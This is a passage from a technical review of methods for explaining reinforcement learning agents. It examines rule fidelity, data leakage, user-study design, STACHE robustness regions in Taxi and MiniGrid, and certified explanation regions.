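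| 10% | 14.2% | 64.6% | 53.3% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 67.4% | 54.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 63.1% | 42.6% |

Keeping even the rare combinations leaves fewer features with a constant level, so the conditions become vague enough to match every state but no longer separate the actions well. The extreme case is Autonomous Policy Explanation, an older method in the same comparison, which keeps all the recorded states and reduces them to the simplest equivalent logical statement. It gave no explanation in the CartPole and Mountain Car environments, where every possible combination of levels occurred with at least one action.

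Rules can have high accuracy even when they fail to predict one of the actions. In Mountain Car, rules with two levels per feature matched every state and had 87.9% accuracy but only 62.7% recall. If recall weights the three actions equally, rules that predicted two actions well and the third almost never would have about this recall. With five levels, accuracy and recall were both 91.6%, but 6.3% of states matched no rule.

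Terra and colleagues also tested the rules by having them choose the actions. In CartPole, two-level rules had an average accuracy of 73.2% but reached only 17.4% of the highest score. They attribute this to mistakes in critical states, where a few can ruin a run. In a simulated mobile network, where the agent tilts antennas to improve the signal, the original agent scored 11.08. One set of rules matched 80.2% of its actions and scored 10.10, while another matched only 70.4% and scored 10.88. The less accurate set did the task better, so success at the task is not a reliable measure of whether an explanation is true.

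### Near-duplicates in recorded play

Terra and colleagues scored their rules on the same recorded states they had used to build them. Their test in the environment also reused starting states from the recordings. They ran ten episodes with random seeds 0 to 9, where a seed is a number that fixes the random choices, including the starting state. The recordings also used seed 0 for the first episode and added one for each new episode. The three public environments limit an episode to 1,000 steps or fewer, so 10,000 steps of recorded play must contain all ten starting states.

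One of the paper's refinements moves the rules' cut-off points to increase F1 on the recorded states. In Mountain Car, this raised F1 from 87.0% to 88.9%, measured on the same states used to adjust the cut-offs. The results therefore measure how well the rules summarise recorded play, and accuracy in new episodes is probably lower.

Holding out a random sample of recorded frames would do little to correct this. Consecutive frames are often almost identical, since a ball or a cart moves only slightly in one step. If 80% of frames go to building the explanations, a held-out frame from the middle of an episode has at least one adjacent frame in that 80% with probability

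$$1-0.2^2=0.96$$

A method could therefore score well by copying the explanation of the most similar frame. This is leakage, because information about the test states has reached the method through their near-duplicates.

Splitting by episode is stricter, because it keeps all the frames of an episode on the same side. But two episodes that start in the same state will be identical if both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Splitting by starting state, seed or game level avoids that problem, though different starts can still lead to near-duplicate states on both sides of the split, as when an agent has steadied the pole in CartPole.

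These splits also give a more realistic measure of the evidence. CartPole episodes end after 500 steps, so 10,000 frames from a good agent may come from only 20 episodes. Holding out a fifth of the episodes leaves 2,000 test frames but only four independent runs.

### Activation rate and rules in larger environments

Rules can also be tested in a different version of the environment, which rules out most near-duplicates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* does this with short logical rules learned from recorded states and actions. Its main measure is the activation rate, which for an action a is

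$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\#\{\text{steps where the agent took } a \text{ and the rules also give } a\}}{\#\{\text{steps where the agent took } a\}}$$

The paper treats a high activation rate as a sign that the agent follows a definite strategy for that action, which may be useful in other settings. The rate is the same as recall, so it ignores states where the rules give an action that the agent didn't take. The rule "always load" would have an activation rate of 100% for loading. A high rate therefore means little without the rules' accuracy, though a low rate does show that the rules miss much of what the agent does.

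The first experiment used RWARE, a simulated warehouse in which two agents deliver requested shelves. The activation rate of the full set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules did not account for most actions. The rate for loading rose considerably, while the rates for movements stayed nearly constant. The paper suggests that movements are harder to describe because an agent can replace one movement with others, for example by making three left turns instead of a right turn, while loading has no such substitute.

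The researchers then applied the rules from this warehouse, which had 32 shelves on an 11 × 10 grid, to play from three harder versions. One had a single requested shelf at a time instead of two, another had 80 shelves on a 20 × 10 grid, and the third combined both changes. Activation rates generally fell, especially in the larger warehouses, but the rate for loading remained fairly high, so the loading rule seems to depend less on warehouse size than the movement rules do. If the runs came from agents trained separately in each version, differences between their policies may explain some of the drop.

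Activation rates changed less in the second environment, Simple Adversary, where two agents defend a landmark against a third. The paper concludes that these rules generalise well, but another of its experiments gives a reason for doubt. When the researchers randomly replaced the constants in the rules, such as directions and distances, the activation rate fell a lot for some features in the warehouse but only slightly in Simple Adversary. The paper takes this to mean that all the features there are about equally important. It could also mean that the rules are too loose for their details to matter, in which case they would seem to generalise to almost any version of the game.

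The same paper offers two ways to compare sets of rules. Both use the formula

$$d(X,Y)=1-\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

For syntactic distance, X and Y are the conditions that the two sets of rules list for an action. For semantic distance, they are the conclusions that the rules reach in the same state, and the distance is averaged over many states. For example, the rule for moving right in the toy policy might be "x > 0 and y > 0" in one set and "x > 1 and y > 0.5" in the other. Their syntactic distance is 1, because they have no condition in common. At B = (2, 1) both rules apply, so the semantic distance is 0. At A = (1, 2) and D = (0.5, 0.5) only the first applies, so the semantic distance is 1 at each. The average over the three states is ⅔, but over states where x and y are both greater than 1 it would be 0.

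In the warehouse, the semantic distance between the two agents' rules fell during training for every action except turning right. The syntactic distance hardly changed, so comparing only the rules' wording would have missed that the agents were becoming more alike.

### Forecasting future reward on held-out recordings

Instead of rules, researchers can share a learned function that produces an explanation for any state. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024), in *CrystalBox*, did this for agents that control computer systems. In one of their tasks, an agent streams a video over the internet and chooses the picture quality of each segment. Its reward combines quality, changes in quality and stalling, when the video stops to load. CrystalBox predicts how much each component c will contribute to the future total if the agent takes action a:

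$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Patel and colleagues begin with two states that have similar histories, but the agent chose medium video quality in the first and high quality in the second. LIME's explanations had the same main features for both actions in both states: recent transmission times, segment sizes and the amount of video already loaded. They were stable but could not account for the different choices. CrystalBox predicted a stalling penalty in the first state and none in the second, which gives a reason for the difference.

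To train CrystalBox, the researchers replayed recordings of network conditions, called traces, and let the agent respond to them. They added up the later rewards for each component and trained a neural network to predict these totals. Some runs began with an action the agent would not have chosen, so that people could also use CrystalBox to ask about alternative actions.

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on traces not used for training, which is much stricter than randomly splitting frames because all the moments in a trace stay together. They compared it with two methods that estimate the future by simulating the agent on traces sampled from the training set. CrystalBox had the lowest error on all three components, for both chosen and alternative actions. It also did best on a second task, controlling how fast a sender transmits data.

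Most of the streaming connections were fast enough for the highest video quality, so an average over all the traces can hide errors in the rare states where the connection is poor. CrystalBox was still the most accurate across all the streaming traces, but by a smaller margin. A separate test measured how well each method warned of large drops in performance. The sampling methods missed every long stall, while CrystalBox detected stalls with high recall and few false alarms. These results are better evidence than the average error that CrystalBox's forecasts hold in the states operators worry about. The held-out traces came from the same sources as the training traces, so the test doesn't show that the forecasts would hold for a different kind of network.

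The test also doesn't establish why the agent acted. It measures whether CrystalBox's forecasts of consequences carry over to new states. CrystalBox could correctly predict that high quality would cause stalling even if the agent had chosen medium quality for another reason.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser form of sharing, in which every state in a group is given the group's average expected reward and average risk of breaking a safety rule. It extends CAPS, the earlier method that groups states into a labelled policy graph. In a navigation task with about 2,000 simulated steps, the graph matched 63.4% of the agent's actions. The normalised error was 30.4% for reward and 44.5% for risk. A group average can therefore be a poor guide to the risk in a particular state, even though it is correct for the group.

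### Grouping states by where the policy leads

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* explains the agent's behavior across a group of states by saying that it is heading for one of the group's "strategic states". The method first estimates f(s, s′), the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy, and treats −log f(s, s′) as the length of that step. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one. The method then groups states connected by likely paths and selects as strategic states those that lie on many of the paths out of the group.

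In Four Rooms, a grid of rooms connected by doors, the groups corresponded almost exactly to the rooms and the strategic states to the doors. VIPER, which imitates a policy with a decision tree, grouped the same states by action. An explanation such as "the agent moves up here" is meant to apply to every state in a VIPER group, but those states are scattered around the grid. In a group based on destination, the agent may move up from one square and left from the next while heading for the same door, so an explanation of its destination can hold in a nearby state even when its action changes.

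A natural measure of coverage would be the share of paths out of a group that pass through its strategic state. The method already counts these paths to select strategic states, so dividing by the total number of outward paths would be easy. In a room with two doors, this share would show how often "the agent is heading for this door" is true.

In larger games, the method considers only states within a few moves of the one it is explaining. The researchers tested its stability in a small version of Pac-Man by removing three random pieces of food from the starting state and repeating the analysis. Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state changed by an average of 0.63 squares. The explanation was fairly stable under this change, but the researchers did not check whether the original explanation was still true without those three pieces.

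The paper also reports a user study with two Pac-Man policies, one trained to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Each participant answered ten questions with the destination-based explanations and ten with a visual version of VIPER's, identifying the policy each time. The researchers received 37 responses and removed five probable duplicates. Participants were more accurate with the destination-based explanations (p = 0.01) and marked fewer than 5% of them as unclear, compared with more than 25% of VIPER's. Because the task was to identify the policy's overall goal, the study does not show whether participants could predict which way Pac-Man would turn in a new state.

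### Asking people to predict the agent

The most direct test with people is to explain the agent's choices in some states, then ask what it will do in others. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation instead of relying on how well they say they understand it. They list several tasks:

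- **Next action:** predict one or more of the agent's next actions.
- **Goal:** choose the agent's overall goal from a list, as in the Pac-Man study.
- **Sub-goal:** predict what the agent will try to achieve over the next few steps.
- **Counterfactual:** identify a change to the state that would alter the action.

In Gyevnar and Towers' formal definition of the next-action task, a participant is given a state s and an explanation of the policy in s, then asked for the action π(s). This tests whether people can read the explanation, but not whether they can reuse it. If the explanation shows the expected reward of every action, for example, the participant only has to choose the largest number. They cite a 2020 study by Madumal and colleagues as an example of this kind of test.

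Gyevnar and Towers's own illustration comes closer to testing whether people can reuse explanations. In a small game, a soldier protects farmers from skeletons. Participants first see the expected rewards of the soldier's actions in "various scenarios", and then predict its action in a test scenario. If that scenario is new and comes without its own explanation, they have to apply what they learned earlier. This also solves a problem the two researchers identify with next-action prediction, where mentioning the action in an explanation of the test scenario would give away the answer. Explanations of other scenarios can mention actions freely.

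The user studies of policy graphs fall between the two designs. In the CAPS study on Mountain Car, participants applied a description shared by many states to a single frame, but only after being told which description was correct. Shefin and colleagues asked 270 people what an agent would do in a high-risk state, why it had chosen its action and whether it would reach its goal safely. For agents with a safety mechanism, average accuracy was 68.9% with explanations of single states, 73.7% with CAPS and 77.4% with xSRL.

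These results are weak evidence of reuse. They combine three questions, only one of which concerns the next action, and participants had also watched videos of the agent failing and succeeding. The figures for CAPS are also inconsistent, because the paper's separate results for the three safe agents average 64.5%, not 73.7%. All nine groups received some explanation, so the study cannot show how well people would have done without one.

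Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation, because people can often guess the agent's action without one. With five possible actions, random guessing is right 20% of the time, but if the soldier moves north in 60% of the test states, always answering "north" is right 60% of the time. For a test of reuse, this group should see the same example states and actions as everyone else, without the explanations. Otherwise, people given explanations may do better only because they have watched the agent play.

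If the agent takes the same action in a test state as in the most similar example, a participant can predict it correctly by copying the example. The most useful test states are therefore those where the agent acts differently than it does in the closest example. A participant who predicts the action correctly in these states has probably learned something about when the agent switches actions.

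## Searching every nearby state in small discrete environments

Recorded play and user studies test an explanation in a sample of nearby states. When an environment has only a few hundred states, a computer can check all of them. Andrew Elashkin and Orna Grumberg do this in *STACHE*, which appeared in December 2025. For one decision by a trained agent, their method returns the starting state's robustness region and its minimal counterfactuals. The robustness region is the connected set of states around the starting state in which the agent takes the same action. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which it takes a different action. The policy must be deterministic, but the method doesn't need access to its internals because it only looks up which action the policy takes in a given state.

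### Distance between states

The user first describes each state by a list of factors and labels every factor as numerical or categorical. A numerical factor, such as a row number, has values in a meaningful order. The values of a categorical factor, such as a colour, can only be the same or different. The distance between states s and s′ is

$$d(s,s')=\sum_{j\in N}|x_j-x'_j|+\sum_{j\in C}\mathbf{1}[x_j\neq x'_j]$$

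where N contains the numerical factors, C contains the categorical ones, and the bracket counts 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

In Taxi, the numerical factors are the cab's row and column, and the categorical ones are the passenger's location and the destination. According to Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documentation, there are 500 states, made up of 25 squares, five passenger locations (the four stands and the cab itself) and four destinations. Two states that differ by two rows, one column and the passenger's location are 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 apart.

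Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is the smallest possible, normally 1. Linking all neighbours turns the set of states into a graph. Each Taxi state has between 9 and 11 neighbours. The links don't depend on the environment's rules. For example, a wall separates the second and third squares of the top row, so the cab needs five moves to get from one to the other, but the two positions are neighbours in the graph.

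### The search

STACHE explores the graph by breadth-first search, which works outwards from the starting state one layer at a time:

1. Put the starting state in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the first state from the queue and look up the policy's action there.
3. If the action is the same as in the starting state, add the state to the region. Put its unseen neighbours at the back of the queue and mark them as seen.
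4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not explore its neighbours.
5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty, then keep the recorded counterfactuals that are closest to the start.

In one of the paper's examples, the cab is at stand R in the top left corner, the passenger is waiting there, and the destination is stand Y. The fully trained policy picks the passenger up. According to the paper, the region contains three states, which differ only in the destination. The policy therefore takes the same action in two of the starting state's nine neighbours and a different action in the other seven. The search then explores those two, finds six new neighbours of each, all with actions other than pickup, and stops. It has checked 22 states: three in the region, seven counterfactuals at distance 1 and 12 at distance 2.

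The agent also picks up passengers at the other stands, but those states are not in the region because every path to them in the graph goes through states where the agent drives.

The search always finds the nearest counterfactual if every combination of factor values is a state. Suppose the nearest one is at distance 3. A shortest path to it changes one factor by one unit at a time, so it passes through states at distances 1 and 2. The policy must take the original action in both, because otherwise one of them would be a nearer counterfactual. The search therefore explores both and reaches the counterfactual. It reaches any other counterfactual at distance 3 in the same way.

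The argument fails if some combinations are not valid states. In Taxi, the episode is normally over when the passenger is waiting at their destination, so a user might leave those combinations out. If the passenger is at Y and the destination is G, the state with these two values swapped is at distance 2, but both direct paths are blocked because one goes through "passenger at G, destination G" and the other through "passenger at Y, destination Y". The search needs at least three steps, for example by way of destination R, and could miss the swapped state if the policy changes its action on every detour. Elashkin and Grumberg assume in their proof that the number of search steps equals the distance. This is true of their Taxi graph, which includes all 500 combinations.

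Unequal step sizes cause a similar failure. If one factor changes in steps of 1 and another in steps of 5, the smallest distance between states is 1, so no link connects states that differ in the second factor.

### Results in Taxi and MiniGrid

The Taxi experiments used untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The second environment was MiniGrid, where an agent in an empty room turns left, turns right or moves forward until it reaches a goal square.

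| State | Policy | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, cab at the waiting passenger | untrained | north | 9 |
| | half-trained | pick up | 3 |
| | fully trained | pick up | 3 |
| Taxi, cab on its way to the passenger | half-trained | north | 1 |
| | fully trained | south | 125 |
| MiniGrid, first state | trained | forward | 16 |
| MiniGrid, second state | trained | forward | 2 |

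Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions of actions that require precision, such as picking up a passenger, and enlarges those of navigation actions. Their evidence from Taxi is one pickup state and one navigation state. Taxi has only 500 states, so they could have computed the region of every state and averaged the sizes for each action, ideally over several training runs.

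The right size for a region depends on the task. A policy that always drove south would have a region of 500 states, the largest possible, and would never collect anyone. When the cab and the passenger are both at R, the destination can be any of the other three stands, so a good policy has a pickup region of exactly three states that can occur in play. If the region were larger, the agent would sometimes try to pick up a passenger who wasn't there, which loses 10 points. South is the first move of a shortest route in 180 of the 500 states, so a good policy's region for driving south can have at most 180 states. A region of 125 is compatible with good driving, but a region of 300 would have to contain mistakes.

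If the action is wrong, a small region is partly good because few nearby states share the mistake. For example, the half-trained policy drives north from the top row, where there is a wall. The cab stays where it is, and because the policy is deterministic, it makes the same move until the episode ends at 200 steps. The region of 1 means that the policy acts differently in all ten neighbouring states, so this mistake does not extend to them, but the size of the region does not measure how much the mistake harms performance.

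The starting state can also be at the edge of a large region, so region size does not measure how far a state can change before the policy chooses a different action. The four regions of the trained policies range from 2 to 125 states, but each has a counterfactual at distance 1.

The paper describes the second MiniGrid state as being on a "razor's edge" because almost any change makes the agent turn instead of moving forward. The task does not require those turns; if it did, a small region would be correct. In the Farama Foundation's *Empty* environment, the reward falls with the number of steps, so the fastest route is best. The goal is in the bottom right corner of a room with 4 × 4 open squares. An agent facing down should keep going until it reaches the bottom row, and one facing right should keep going until it reaches the last column, because turning earlier means turning twice. Moving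 forward is therefore the only best action in 24 combinations of position and direction, all connected in the graph. The regions of 2 and 16 are both smaller, so the agent wastes steps near both states.

This also contradicts the paper's claim that, in the first state, a sideways shift of one square logically forces the agent to turn. Forward is still the fastest move from any open square to the side.

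### The same action for different reasons

A robustness region covers nearby states where the policy's action stays the same, but an explanation can fail inside it. In the navigation state for the fully trained Taxi policy, the cab is in the top row, one square to the right of R, the passenger is waiting at Y, and the destination is G. Two of its neighbours differ from it only in where the passenger is, which is waiting at B in one and already in the cab in the other. Because there is a wall to the right of the cab, south is the only best move in both, so both belong to the region if the policy is optimal there. The table shows what an optimal policy does when one factor changes.

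| Change | Passenger waiting at B | Passenger in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| None | south | south |
| Destination becomes R | south | west |
| Passenger is waiting at R | west | west |

The explanation "the agent drives south because of where the passenger is, and the destination doesn't matter" is true when the passenger is waiting at B but false when the passenger is in the cab, even though the two states are neighbours in the same region.

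Beechey and colleagues found a similar difference when they calculated Shapley values for an optimal Taxi policy in two states where the cab drives south. In the first state, the passenger was waiting at B to go to G. The passenger's location contributed most, and the destination had a small negative value. They suggest that knowing only the destination could make the agent more likely to head there too early. In the second state, the passenger was on board and going to B, and the passenger's location and the destination contributed about equally.

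A plausible explanation can still be wrong. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same researchers reported that the cab's y coordinate contributed much more to performance than its x coordinate. They gave the sensible reason that knowing y helps the agent avoid trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. In the later paper, they report that they had accidentally swapped the two values.

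To test whether an explanation holds across a region, a researcher has to compare explanations as well as actions. In Taxi this would be easy:

1. Store the policy's action in all 500 states.
2. For each state in the region, list the factors that can alter the action when they change alone. There are 15 such changes per state, and their results are already stored.
3. Compare each list with the one for the starting state.
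4. Report the share of matching lists at each distance from the start.

*STACHE* doesn't include this comparison. The same procedure works for other kinds of explanation if the second and third steps test whether the starting state's unchanged explanation is still true. A rule or a surrogate can be checked directly against the stored actions.

Every state in a robustness region has the same region, because membership depends only on the agent's action and on whether the states are connected. A stability score that compared regions would therefore be perfect for any two states in the same region, even if different factors determined the agent's action in each.

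Minimal counterfactuals do differ from state to state, but they can mislead. For the navigation state, the paper shows a neighbouring cab position from which the policy drives west. This is almost certainly the square below, because a wall blocks the way west from the squares on either side. From there, the routes to the passenger at Y that start west and south are equally short. The counterfactual therefore shows which of two equally good routes the policy takes, and a user could wrongly conclude from it that the cab had to turn there.

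### Factors, unreachable states and large environments

A region depends on how the user describes the states. If the user treated the destination as fixed, the pickup region would shrink from three states to one, even though the policy is the same. In MiniGrid, Elashkin and Grumberg treat direction as categorical, so a half turn counts as a change of 1, the same as a quarter turn. Counting quarter turns instead would make the distance 2 and remove a link from the graph. They warn that counterfactuals may be hard to interpret if the factors are raw pixels.

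Many states in a region may never occur. In Taxi, for example, only 404 of the 500 states can arise in play. In the other 96, the passenger is waiting at their own destination but the cab is somewhere else. The network still outputs an action for these states, although it has never encountered them.

The pickup region probably has a related problem at its edge. It includes three of the four possible destinations, and the missing one is probably R, where the passenger already is. The state with destination R occurs only at the end of an episode, when the agent no longer has to act, but STACHE would still report it as a minimal counterfactual.

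Even states that occur in play may be unreachable from the starting state, because the destination is fixed during an episode. If the trained policy takes a shortest route in every state that can occur, then, given the map, at least 64 of the 125 states in the navigation region have a different destination from the starting state. Those states help show what the policy responds to, but they are less relevant to someone who wants to know whether an explanation will still be true a few seconds later. A separate count of the states reachable from the starting state would help that user.

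The main obstacle in larger environments is the number of states to check. The search has to cover every state in the region and along its boundary, which means at most 500 states in Taxi. With 38 factors of ten values each, there would be 10³⁸ combinations. The states in a continuous space cannot be listed, so researchers certify regions by sampling.

For large discrete spaces, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a truncated version, STACHE-CUTOFF. It searches in the same way until it finds a first counterfactual, then checks the remaining states at that distance and stops. It returns all the minimal counterfactuals, under the same condition as the full search, but only part of the region. For the pickup state, it would check 10 states instead of 22.

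The number of states the search must check now depends on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. With 38 numerical factors, none of them at the end of its range, there are 2,965 states within distance 2, about 76,000 within distance 3 and about 1.5 million within distance 4. The truncated search is therefore practical when a small change alters the action. It also guarantees that the policy takes the same action in every state closer than the nearest counterfactual. For the Taxi navigation state, however, the nearest counterfactual is at distance 1, so the guarantee covers only the starting state, and the search would not reveal that the region has 125 states.

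### Scoring counterfactual states in a larger system

When a method can't search every state, it may return a counterfactual that is neither the nearest nor realistic. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, scored four methods on properties like these. Their software library, EARL, generates counterfactual states for reinforcement learning agents. They tested it on an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme, where each state has 38 features, such as bike counts and weather. They chose 100 states where the best and worst actions differed greatly in value.

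One method, GANterfactual-RL, trains a neural network to turn a state into a similar one where the agent would act differently. The other three are versions of a method from *RACCER* (2023), which measures distance by the number of actions between two states. The basic version searches through sequences of actions from the current state. It favors counterfactuals that are a few actions away, lie on paths the policy is likely to take, and can be reached reliably even if the environment is partly random. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, and RACCER-Rewind looks for changes to past actions.

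| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that differ from the original state | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Time per counterfactual | under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |

The first row shows sparsity, a measure of similarity. The methods score almost the same on a second measure, proximity, ranging from 0.557 to 0.567. Gajcin and colleagues write that RACCER did slightly better than the others on proximity, but their table marks higher scores as better, and RACCER's score is the lowest.

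A counterfactual counts as plausible if it meets three conditions at each station: the station holds no more bikes than its capacity, lends out no more than its capacity, and has a shortage smaller than its capacity. The RACCER versions score 100% because they search among states that the simulator can produce. GANterfactual-RL generates the features without accounting for how they depend on one another. These conditions are a minimum standard, since a state can meet all three even if the stations together hold more bikes than the scheme owns.

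Similarity and plausibility can conflict. Moving one bike from one station to another changes two bike counts, so under STACHE's distance the new state is at least 2 away from the original. Adding a bike at one station without removing one elsewhere is a change of only 1. A search for the nearest counterfactual would rank the second change as closer, even though the agent cannot make it.

These scores describe the counterfactual state but do not measure whether an explanation holds in other states. Even the RACCER counterfactuals with the fewest changes differ from the original state in about 12 of the 38 features, so a user cannot tell which differences altered the decision. Restoring these features to their original values one at a time, and checking the policy's action each time, would show which of them the new action depends on. This would take about 12 extra queries per counterfactual,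 though some of the intermediate states might be implausible.

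## Certifying a region in continuous state spaces

STACHE finds a robustness region by checking every state in it, which is impossible when features such as speed or angle vary continuously. Researchers can still look for a region around a state where that state's explanation, reused unchanged, stays faithful. A guarantee limits how badly or how often the explanation fails inside the region.

Two methods search for such a region using only the model's outputs. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, 2024) look for the largest cube around an input. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, 2024) look for the largest box, whose sides can have different lengths. Both teams tested their methods on classifiers and artificial functions, not on policies. Work on the linear pieces of neural networks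 and on proofs by a verifier does include trained reinforcement learning agents.

To apply either search to a policy, a user must choose one number for the explanation to predict, such as the score of the chosen action, and set the largest acceptable error. The user must also give every feature a scale and a range. The search then queries the policy at arbitrary combinations of feature values, which for a robot can include postures it could not physically hold.

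A surrogate can have a small error in the score and still predict the wrong action. In the toy policy, the surrogate from A = (1, 2) is 2x + y − 2. At (0.04, 1.9) the true score is 0.076, but the surrogate predicts −0.02. The error is less than 0.1, yet the surrogate predicts a move to the left when the agent moves right. A user who cares about actions should therefore measure how often the surrogate predicts the agent's action.

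### The largest cube around a state

Dhurandhar and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, where g is the model and e is the explanation computed at the original input x₀. The user sets a threshold θ, and the method looks for the largest half-width w that satisfies

$$1-|g(x)-e(x)|\ge\theta\quad\text{for every } x \text{ within } w \text{ of } x_0 \text{ in each feature}$$

In the toy policy, the surrogate's error is (x − 1)(y − 2), which reaches w² at the corners of a square of half-width w around A. With θ = 0.75, the error can be at most 0.25, so the largest half-width is 0.5. If the surrogate only had to give the right action, the largest half-width would be ⅔.

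The search works as follows:

1. Choose a trial half-width, sample states from the cube and query the model at each.
2. If every sampled state meets the threshold, accept the cube and try a larger one.
3. If any sampled state fails, try a half-width midway between the largest accepted one and the one that failed.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the largest accepted cube.

Each round samples only the part of the current cube that lies outside the last accepted cube. The simplest strategy samples that part uniformly. A second strategy picks random centres and samples around each of them. The third also samples around random centres, but repeatedly discards the half of the centres where fidelity looks highest and spends the remaining queries on the rest.

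For uniform sampling with Q queries, the guarantee has the form

$$\Pr[\hat f-f^*\le\varepsilon]\ge 1-e^{-Qp}$$

Here f* is the lowest fidelity anywhere in the region, f̂ is the lowest fidelity among the samples, and p is the share of the region where fidelity is within ε of f*. If p is 1%, then 1,000 queries have at least a 99.995% chance of finding a state with fidelity within ε of f*. If p is one in a million, the bound falls to 0.1%. The user doesn't know p, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, but the estimate will also miss any small area of failures that no sample reached.

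Their synthetic experiment shows how this can happen. The function and the explanation are both linear near the origin, with slopes of 1 and 0.75 in every feature, so the correct half-width with d features is 1/d. With ten features and 10,000 queries per region, the second strategy returned an average half-width of 0.117 instead of 0.1. A cube with that half-width has 4.8 times the correct volume. The explanation falls below the threshold only in two opposite corners, which together are about one part in 44 million of the larger cube. Random samples will almost never land there, and the agent may never go there either.

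The other tests applied LIME and SHAP to two tabular datasets and two image datasets. LIME's cubes were typically much larger than SHAP's. SHAP typically fits the original input perfectly, while LIME often fits it less well but stays above the fidelity threshold further away. For one applicant in a dataset of credit applications, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the original input, so LIME had no cube, but SHAP did.

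Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested reusing explanations on the credit data by looking for a set of LIME explanations whose regions covered all the other applicants. This took less than 20% of the queries needed to explain each applicant separately. An applicant counted as covered if their values for the 60% of features that LIME ranked highest were inside the region. The fidelity of the reused explanations still met the threshold with high probability.

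A separate comparison measured explanation stability rather than reuse, using fresh explanations computed inside and outside the regions of 22 applicants. On average, fresh explanations shared 85% of their top five features with the original explanation inside a region and 77% outside it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues say the method could also certify counterfactuals, by applying the same change to other inputs and checking whether the decision still changes. In the toy policy, the nearest counterfactual to A lowers x by 1, which is just enough to change the action. It fails as soon as x is slightly greater than 1, so it has no certified region. Lowering x by 1.5 changes the action at A and throughout a square of half-width 0.5 around it.

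A user who knows the model's maximum slope l can certify a first region without any queries. If the explanation is linear with slopes α and exact at x₀, its error stays below a tolerance t within the distance

$$\frac{t}{\lVert\alpha\rVert+l}$$

For the toy policy at A with t = 0.25, this distance is about 0.055, roughly a ninth of the true half-width. The formula assumes that the model and the explanation move in opposite directions as fast as possible, but near A they move together.

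### Boxes that may fail in 1% of their volume

Havasi and colleagues build on the rules of Anchors, a method for classifiers by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. They use intervals of continuous features as a rule's conditions, and require a surrogate to stay faithful rather than the prediction to stay constant. A user can check whether the explanation applies to a new state by comparing each feature with its lower and upper limits.

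They call the share of a box's volume where the surrogate is faithful its purity. In their experiments, a box must have at least 99% purity with 99% confidence. Suppose someone fixes a box in advance and tests random states from it. If its purity were below 99%, the chance that n independent states would all pass is less than 0.99ⁿ, so the required number is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{\log 0.01}{\log 0.99}\right\rceil=459$$

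Because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01, a box that is not pure enough has less than a 1% chance of passing. This bound does not depend on the number of features in the state or on any assumption about the policy. Dhurandhar and colleagues cannot give such a simple figure because they try to rule out failures everywhere in the region, including in pockets too small to sample.

The calculation is valid only if the box was chosen before sampling. Suppose a search tries 100 boxes, each with slightly less than 99% purity. Each has almost a 1% chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about

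$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

The search would then return a box that passed by luck. Dividing the 1% risk equally among 100 tests solves this, but increases the number of states per test from 459 to 917. Havasi and colleagues don't know in advance how many tests they will need, so they make each test stricter than the last, keeping the total risk at or below 1%. Under their formula, the first test needs about 510 states and the hundredth about 1,340. They also draw new states for every test, because the search shaped the box to avoid failures among the earlier states, so those states can't test it fairly.

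Finding the largest box is much harder than testing one. In the toy policy with a tolerance of 0.25, a box centred on A is faithful throughout if its half-widths a and b satisfy ab ≤ 0.25. Every box with ab = 0.25 has an area of 1, whether it is a square or a long strip, and the two extremes barely overlap. With D features, Havasi and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of

$$\binom{D}{\lfloor D/2\rfloor}$$

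queries in the worst case to come within a fixed factor of the largest volume. This is 252 for ten features but about 155 million for 30.

Their algorithm finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest. It first finds an interval for each feature separately, with the others fixed at their original values, then merges small groups of features into larger ones. At each merge, it samples states, finds a box that contains many faithful states and no unfaithful ones, and tests the box on new samples. If any new sample is unfaithful, the algorithm rejects the box and looks for another that also excludes that sample. Because of this strict test, the accepted boxes are much purer than required, usually around 99.99%.

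The table compares the algorithm with a greedy one that widens a small box step by step. The surrogates are linear, and the models are random forests, which average many decision trees. The typical side, measured in standard deviations of the features, is the side length of a cube whose log-volume equals the reported average.

| Dataset | Features | Typical side, greedy | Typical side, new algorithm | Queries, greedy | Queries, new algorithm |
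|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 187,000 | 16,000 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 498,000 | 52,000 |
| Cancer | 30 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1,700,000 | 245,000 |

On the cancer data, the new boxes had more than 10¹⁴ times the volume, but their sides were only about three times as long. Volume exaggerates differences between methods when there are many dimensions, so the length of each side is more useful to someone reading the explanation. A small policy network processes each query almost instantly, so the number of queries would not be an obstacle.

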